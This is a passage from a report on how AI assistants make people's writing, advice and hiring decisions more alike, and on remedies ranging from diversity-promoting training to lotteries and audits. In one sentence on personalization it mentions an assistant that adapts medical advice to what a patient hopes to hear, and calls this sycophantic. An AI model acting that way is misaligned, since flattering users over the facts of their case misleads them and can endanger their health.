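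The timing makes this a weak test. The later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters could have been using it regularly. The models Spiro used did not yet exist, so nobody could have copied them directly. The sample was also small. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be enough to reliably detect an effect of the observed size, but the standard error in the paper implies that about 1,300 would be needed.

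In another test, Spiro compared how much people and models overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterward. Before ChatGPT, for instance, both overestimated by about 25 percentage points on technology questions. Spiro infers that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data.

This is plausible, but the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant. The early correlation may also be inflated. About three-quarters of the questions were resolved before ChatGPT's launch, so the models' pattern and the early human pattern are based largely on the same outcomes.

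### Why real use can look milder than experiments

Laboratory studies suggested that AI would make writing more alike in content as well as style, and bring people's decisions closer together. The Kaggle data show a clear change in wording but not in approach, and the forecasts show no detectable change. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the laboratory results, because in most experiments everyone in the AI group has access to AI, while many people in the wider population still write or decide without it.

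A small change in published text is compatible with a substantial effect on the writers who use AI, as a rough calculation from Agarwal and colleagues' results shows. Similarity between Indian and American essays rose by 0.44 standard deviations when both groups had AI, and by an average of 0.17 when only one did. If a fifth of all writers used AI, both writers would have it in 4% of pairs and only one would in 32%, so average similarity would rise by only about 0.07 standard deviations. If half used it, the rise would be about 0.2.

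Experiments may also lead people to use AI more than they would choose to. Padmakumar and He required writers to request suggestions, and Conlon and Schwardmann assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot. Metaculus forecasters could ignore AI and had reason to, since the crowd's average squared error, 0.084, was about half that of the best model. Someone asking about an unfamiliar illness or a legal problem has less reason to ignore AI.

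## Remedies that aim to restore diversity

A method that makes a model's answers to every request more varied would help someone naming a café but could harm someone asking how much of a medicine to take. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on stories, jokes and lists, where many answers are acceptable. Remedies also address different problems. A developer who stops a model from repeating itself may not make it less like its competitors, and employers who buy from different vendors may still share errors.

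### Changing what training rewards

The KL penalty combines two quantities. Cross-entropy is high when the tuned model gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given, and entropy is high when the tuned model spreads its probability over many answers. The penalty is beta times cross-entropy minus entropy, so one setting controls both. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, called w here, in a method named Soft Preference Learning. Training then maximizes

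average reward + w × entropy − beta × cross-entropy

which is ordinary RLHF when w equals beta. The optimum is

tuned probability ∝ starting probability^(beta / w) × e^(reward / w)

so w now controls how much training amplifies a majority. Suppose raters prefer answer A by 60 to 40, the starting model gives A and B equally often, and beta is 0.1. The tuned model gives A 98.3% of the time if w is 0.1, 69% if w is 0.5 and 60% if w is 1.

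Raising beta to 1 would also produce A 60% of the time here, but it would preserve any bias in the starting model. If the starting model gave B 90% of the time, the tuned model would give A only 14% of the time, compared with 55% when beta is 0.1 and w is 1.

Slocum and colleagues tested a version of DPO with the same two weights. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public set of human preferences, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine comparisons. In six of the nine, it also beat every sampling method they tried.

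Quality still fell as w rose, and the best settings lay between ordinary tuning and a w of 1. Careless ratings may be one reason, because ordinary tuning partly filters them out by amplifying the majority. If A were the correct answer to a medical question, raising w from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the model's accuracy from 98.3% to 69%.

In the team's math tests, the new method outperformed DPO by 10% on hard grade-school problems with 128 attempts at each, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The extra variety therefore helps someone who can check many answers and keep a good one, but most people who ask for advice read one answer and can't easily check it.

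In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO objective but change the pairs of answers the model learns from. For each prompt, they sample many answers and score them with a reward model. They use the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring. A threshold, set as a percentage of the range of scores, determines which answers count as high or low.

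For example, suppose four metaphors for time get these scores: a graceful river 10, a thief 9, a clumsy river 2 and a sandwich 1. With a threshold of 20%, answers within 1.8 points of the top or bottom qualify. DPO would teach the model to prefer the graceful river to the sandwich, while the new method would teach it to prefer the thief to the clumsy river.

In one test, models invented people by giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The table shows the number of distinct entries as a share of all valid ones, averaged over the three attributes:

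| Model | Distinct entries | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before further training | 24.1% | 0.141 |
| The same model after DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 |
| The same model after the new method | 54.1% | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 0.140 |

Lanchantin and colleagues describe the result as 45.6% more diverse than DPO, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points. The share of distinct entries was more than six times as high as with DPO.

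The gains were smaller in longer writing. When models listed five keywords for a story, the new method's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. Llama then wrote a paragraph from each list. The paragraphs based on the new method's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, with a quality score about 2% lower. All the quality scores came from a reward model, so it isn't known whether readers would agree with them. In advice, this method would favor unusual answers with high scores, whether they were good ideas or errors that the reward model missed.

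### Setting how often each perspective appears

Some questions have a small number of reasonable positions, and a developer may care more about the balance between them than about wording. Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose a target, such as each side of a dispute appearing half the time. Training then maximizes

average reward − beta × distance from the starting model − lambda × distance from the target mix

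where both distances are KL divergences. For a single prompt, the optimum is

share of a perspective ∝ (its share under RLHF)^(1 − a) × (its target share)^a

with a equal to lambda / (lambda + beta). Suppose RLHF with a beta of 0.1 would produce side A 98.3% of the time and the target is an even split. A lambda of 0.1 brings A's share down to 88%, and a lambda of 0.9 brings it down to 60%. Dierking and colleagues prove that the proportions of the answers within each perspective stay as RLHF would set them. The model can therefore still argue each side in much the same way every time.

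Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one judge model to identify the prompts on which a dispute matters and another to rate where each answer falls between the two sides. It then compares the combined ratings from these prompts with the target. In a preliminary test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training moved the balance on one value difference closer to its target while a reward pushed the model toward one side of a different value difference.

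If the ratings are combined across questions, a model could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Everyone who asked the same question would then get the same advice. Balance on each question therefore matters more for homogenized advice, although Dierking and colleagues consider overall balance the more natural goal.

Even if a model's answers split equally between two sides of a question, each user gets one side by chance and may not learn that the other exists. An answer that explains both sides would usually serve the user better, but a model that always gave such answers would score low on most measures of diversity.

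*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on a range of valid outputs, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on varied human answers can also widen a model's range, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found with surveys.

Most of these tests measure only how much one model repeats itself. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) also measured similarity between models after altering their weights or internal activity to encourage unusual ideas. On tasks with answers of a sentence or a paragraph, similarity between models fell by only 2.5% to 6.3%. Making each model's answers more varied may do little to reduce the similarity between models that learned from similar text.

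### Why a higher temperature does little

Developers who build on a finished model can raise its temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over possible next tokens. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show why this often fails. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 trials. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of trials, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

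Temperature divides the gap between the logarithms of two answers' probabilities. In some of the tests, this gap was 14, which gave the favored answer odds of about 1.2 million to one. Reducing those odds to 70 to 30, a gap of 0.85, would take a temperature of nearly 17. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The smallest gap that Jang and colleagues report, 3.75, would need a temperature of about 4.4 to reach 70 to 30.

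Higher temperatures also damage long answers, because temperature affects the choice of every token. If a higher setting raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.01% to 1%, the chance that a 100-token answer contains at least one rises from 1% to 63%, and later tokens build on the mistake. At a temperature of 1.4, one story about a doctor that Slocum and colleagues generated turned into non-words and fragments of computer code.

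Raising the temperature works better when tuning has narrowed a model only moderately. If a model picks one of two short answers 98.3% of the time, a temperature of 2 would lower that to 88%. It would also make the model less reliable on any question where the answer it usually picks is correct.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

When asked for the probabilities in a single reply, GPT-4o gave 70% for A and 30% for B, the distribution it had failed to produce. Zhang and colleagues use this ability in verbalized sampling, a prompt that requests several responses with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. Their explanation is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a familiar joke when the request is for one joke and a spread resembling the training text when it is for a distribution.

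On poems, stories and jokes, answers obtained this way were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as answers requested one at a time. Human raters also compared pairs of answers, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

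Asking for a plain list produced nearly all the improvement for jokes, but adding probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories. Someone who wants ideas can therefore start by asking for several at once.

Verbalized sampling recovers some of the variety that tuning removed. Poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model had a diversity score of 45.4% before post-training. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with ordinary requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Quality fell somewhat, especially in smaller models, though asking the model to reason first avoided the loss in larger ones. On questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as naming a US state, nearly all the answers remained correct. That result doesn't apply to a question with one right answer, where at least four of five different answers must be wrong. A list of possible diagnoses with probabilities can still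 help a doctor by showing how uncertain the diagnosis is.

Verbalized sampling could also help by making training examples more varied. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 math questions each and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three math tests. Training on questions requested one at a time, which were less varied, lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

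It is less clear that the method would make users' choices more varied. If everyone asks for five metaphors and takes the first, they may all still choose the river. Asking a second company's assistant may not add much variety either, because both assistants may have been trained on similar text.

### Personalization

Personalization could keep people from becoming more alike even if every company's model is the same. It depends on steerability, a model's ability to adopt a stated perspective, and one-sided training can weaken that ability. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but stops when it learns that the user is vegan.

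Knowing a user's demographic group is not enough to restore diversity. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as invented people with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and political party. In a smaller test that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, the answer never changed for 57% of combinations. The combined answers were also far from those of real Americans, with an error of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The error was 0.22 when the model instead estimated how the public would answer. Matching the invented people to actual survey respondents did not remove the gap. Personalizing by group could therefore preserve differences between groups while making people within each group more alike.

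Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question reduced the error by 21%. This is useful for simulating a survey, but changing a user's advice by rewording their question does not make the advice suit them better.

Personal details should also affect only the parts of an answer they are relevant to. The right dose of a medicine can depend on a patient's weight but not on what the patient hopes to hear, and an assistant that adapts to such hopes is being sycophantic. The training that taught Olmo to challenge users when the situation called for it is a better example for advice, because it was meant to fit the answer to the problem rather than to produce variety for its own sake.

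### Using different models

If a model can't be made more varied, users and institutions can turn to several. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 open-weight models on requests from real users. Each model produced 50 answers per request. The score adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that 50 answers could achieve:

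| Choice of model | Score |
|---|---|
| A random model for each request | 18.1% |
| The best model overall | 23.8% |
| The two best models, with 25 answers each | 23.8% |
| A trained program that picks a model for each request | 26.3% |
| The best model for each request, known in advance | 33.0% |

Different models did best on different requests, but benefiting from this required knowing which model to choose. Switching between models at random made the results worse because many were weaker than the best one. On a second set of requests, the advantage of the program that selected a model for each request was not statistically significant.

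For questions with right answers, correlated errors limit the gain from adding models. Doubling Kohli's panel from nine models to 18 with the same error correlation would raise its effective number only from 2.2 to 2.4. Halving the correlation among the original nine would raise it to 3.5. A buyer should therefore look for evidence that a new model makes different mistakes, which a different brand name does not guarantee. Accuracy matters too, as Kim and colleagues found in a simulated job market.

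Combining the models in an ensemble works well for factual questions, where the goal is to cancel errors, but it does not end monoculture. If every employer uses the same ensemble, they will all reject any applicant it wrongly rates poorly.

### What shared data cannot provide

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They compare these with models each trained on its own data. If five independently trained models each have a 10% chance of misjudging an applicant, all five will do so 0.001% of the time (0.1^5).

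One obstacle is missing information. Suppose 1% of past applicants were well qualified but had an unusual background. A random sample of 100 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample might then reject such people. It takes 459 records to bring that chance below 1%, and 688 to bring it below 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data needed grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the acceptable rate of shared failure. Training more models on the same records doesn't help, because those records contain no evidence about the missing group.

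Other errors come from chance in the training process, such as its random starting point. Retraining on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are replicable, meaning that if the random choices stay the same, different samples of data almost always lead to the same prediction about a person. If a method's single-model error rate for the person is q and two samples lead to different predictions with probability at most d, the chance that k retrained models all fail is at most

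(2q + √d)^k

for at least a share 1 − √d of possible datasets. With q at 10%, d at 1% and five models, the bound is 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

Replicability requires so much data that training each model on a separate set usually takes less. Dividing a fixed amount of data makes each model less accurate, but Cohen and colleagues point to an earlier result in which two models trained on separate halves had a better guarantee against failing together than one model trained on all the data and used twice. That result applies to the average over all cases and assumes that some available rule fits the data perfectly.

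The proofs cover yes-or-no classifiers, not language models, and extending them to models with shared pretrained parts remains future work. Still, the problem of missing information probably applies to assistants. If several companies train their assistants on public text that lacks useful information about a rare illness, consulting all of them cannot supply the missing facts, and their agreement may give a patient false confidence.

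### Choosing at random among near-equals

Employers that share an algorithm can vary their decisions without building another one by selecting candidates partly at random, an approach Creel favors. In 2024, Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson argued that decisions about who receives scarce resources should be randomized when they rely on machine learning.

In an invented example, five employers use the same scores for 100 applicants, and each interviews 20. The people ranked 16th to 25th have almost equal scores. The upper five of these ten would pass an interview 52% of the time and the lower five 48%. The employers can all interview the top 20, or each can interview the top 15 and draw five of the next ten at random. If applicants who pass at one employer pass at all of them, and everyone who passes gets an offer but takes only one job, the results for these ten people are:

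| | Everyone interviews the top 20 | Each employer draws five at random |
|---|---|---|
| People with no interview | 5 | 0.3 |
| Passes per employer | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| People hired in total | 2.6 | 4.8 |

The main objection is that random selection sacrifices accuracy. The loss here is a tenth of a successful interview per employer, but it would be larger if the candidates differed more. If the top five would pass 70% of the time and the bottom five 30%, each employer's successful interviews would fall from 3.5 to 2.5 on average. Employers therefore need to know how large a difference in scores is meaningful, because a wider lottery sacrifices more accuracy.

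Total hiring rises because the employers stop competing for the same five people. If they would otherwise have moved down the list until every job was filled, as Hedden and Raghavan assume, the lottery changes who is hired but not how many people are. The lottery also doesn't help anyone ranked below 25th. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a strong applicant 80th, all five employers still reject that person.

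Lotteries suit scarce goods that several people deserve about equally. They make little sense for medical or legal questions, because giving one person a correct answer does not prevent others from getting one.

### Audits and law

Regulators can try to detect shared rejection instead of preventing it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommends that they test for adverse impact in each position, because totals across positions can hide disparities, as they did in the pymetrics records.

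New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The city's guidance allows a vendor to give the auditor data from several employers, and its sample calculation appears to merge all of it. An audit of merged data could miss disparities in individual positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether the law covers them.

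The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Companies that supply or use them must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Neither law requires anyone to measure whether many employers are rejecting the same person. CMS's *When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026), a law firm note, argues more broadly that existing rules focus on individual employers and are poorly suited to this problem. It advises employers to ask vendors about their training data, what their tools optimize for and how widely competitors use them. An employer can act on the answers, but it can't see what happens to its applicants elsewhere.

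To audit correlation between firms' hiring decisions, regulators would need records that follow applicants from one employer to another. They could then compare the share of applicants whom every employer rejects with the share expected from independent decisions, as the pymetrics study did. A large excess would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a shared error. Proving one would require evidence about how well applicants do the job, including some whom the algorithm would have rejected.

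American regulators don't routinely collect such records. Large employers report their workforce demographics each year, but only as totals. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* suggests using investigative powers to obtain data from vendors, or looking for signs of exclusion in national surveys of how long people search for work.

It also recommends monitoring how many employers depend on each supplier. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, so a long outage there could disrupt hiring at many firms. But market share is an imperfect guide to correlation, because one vendor can sell different models and models from separate vendors can reject the same people.

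Independent researchers could test for that directly if they had access to the data. The study proposes that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and the study acknowledges that its findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same.
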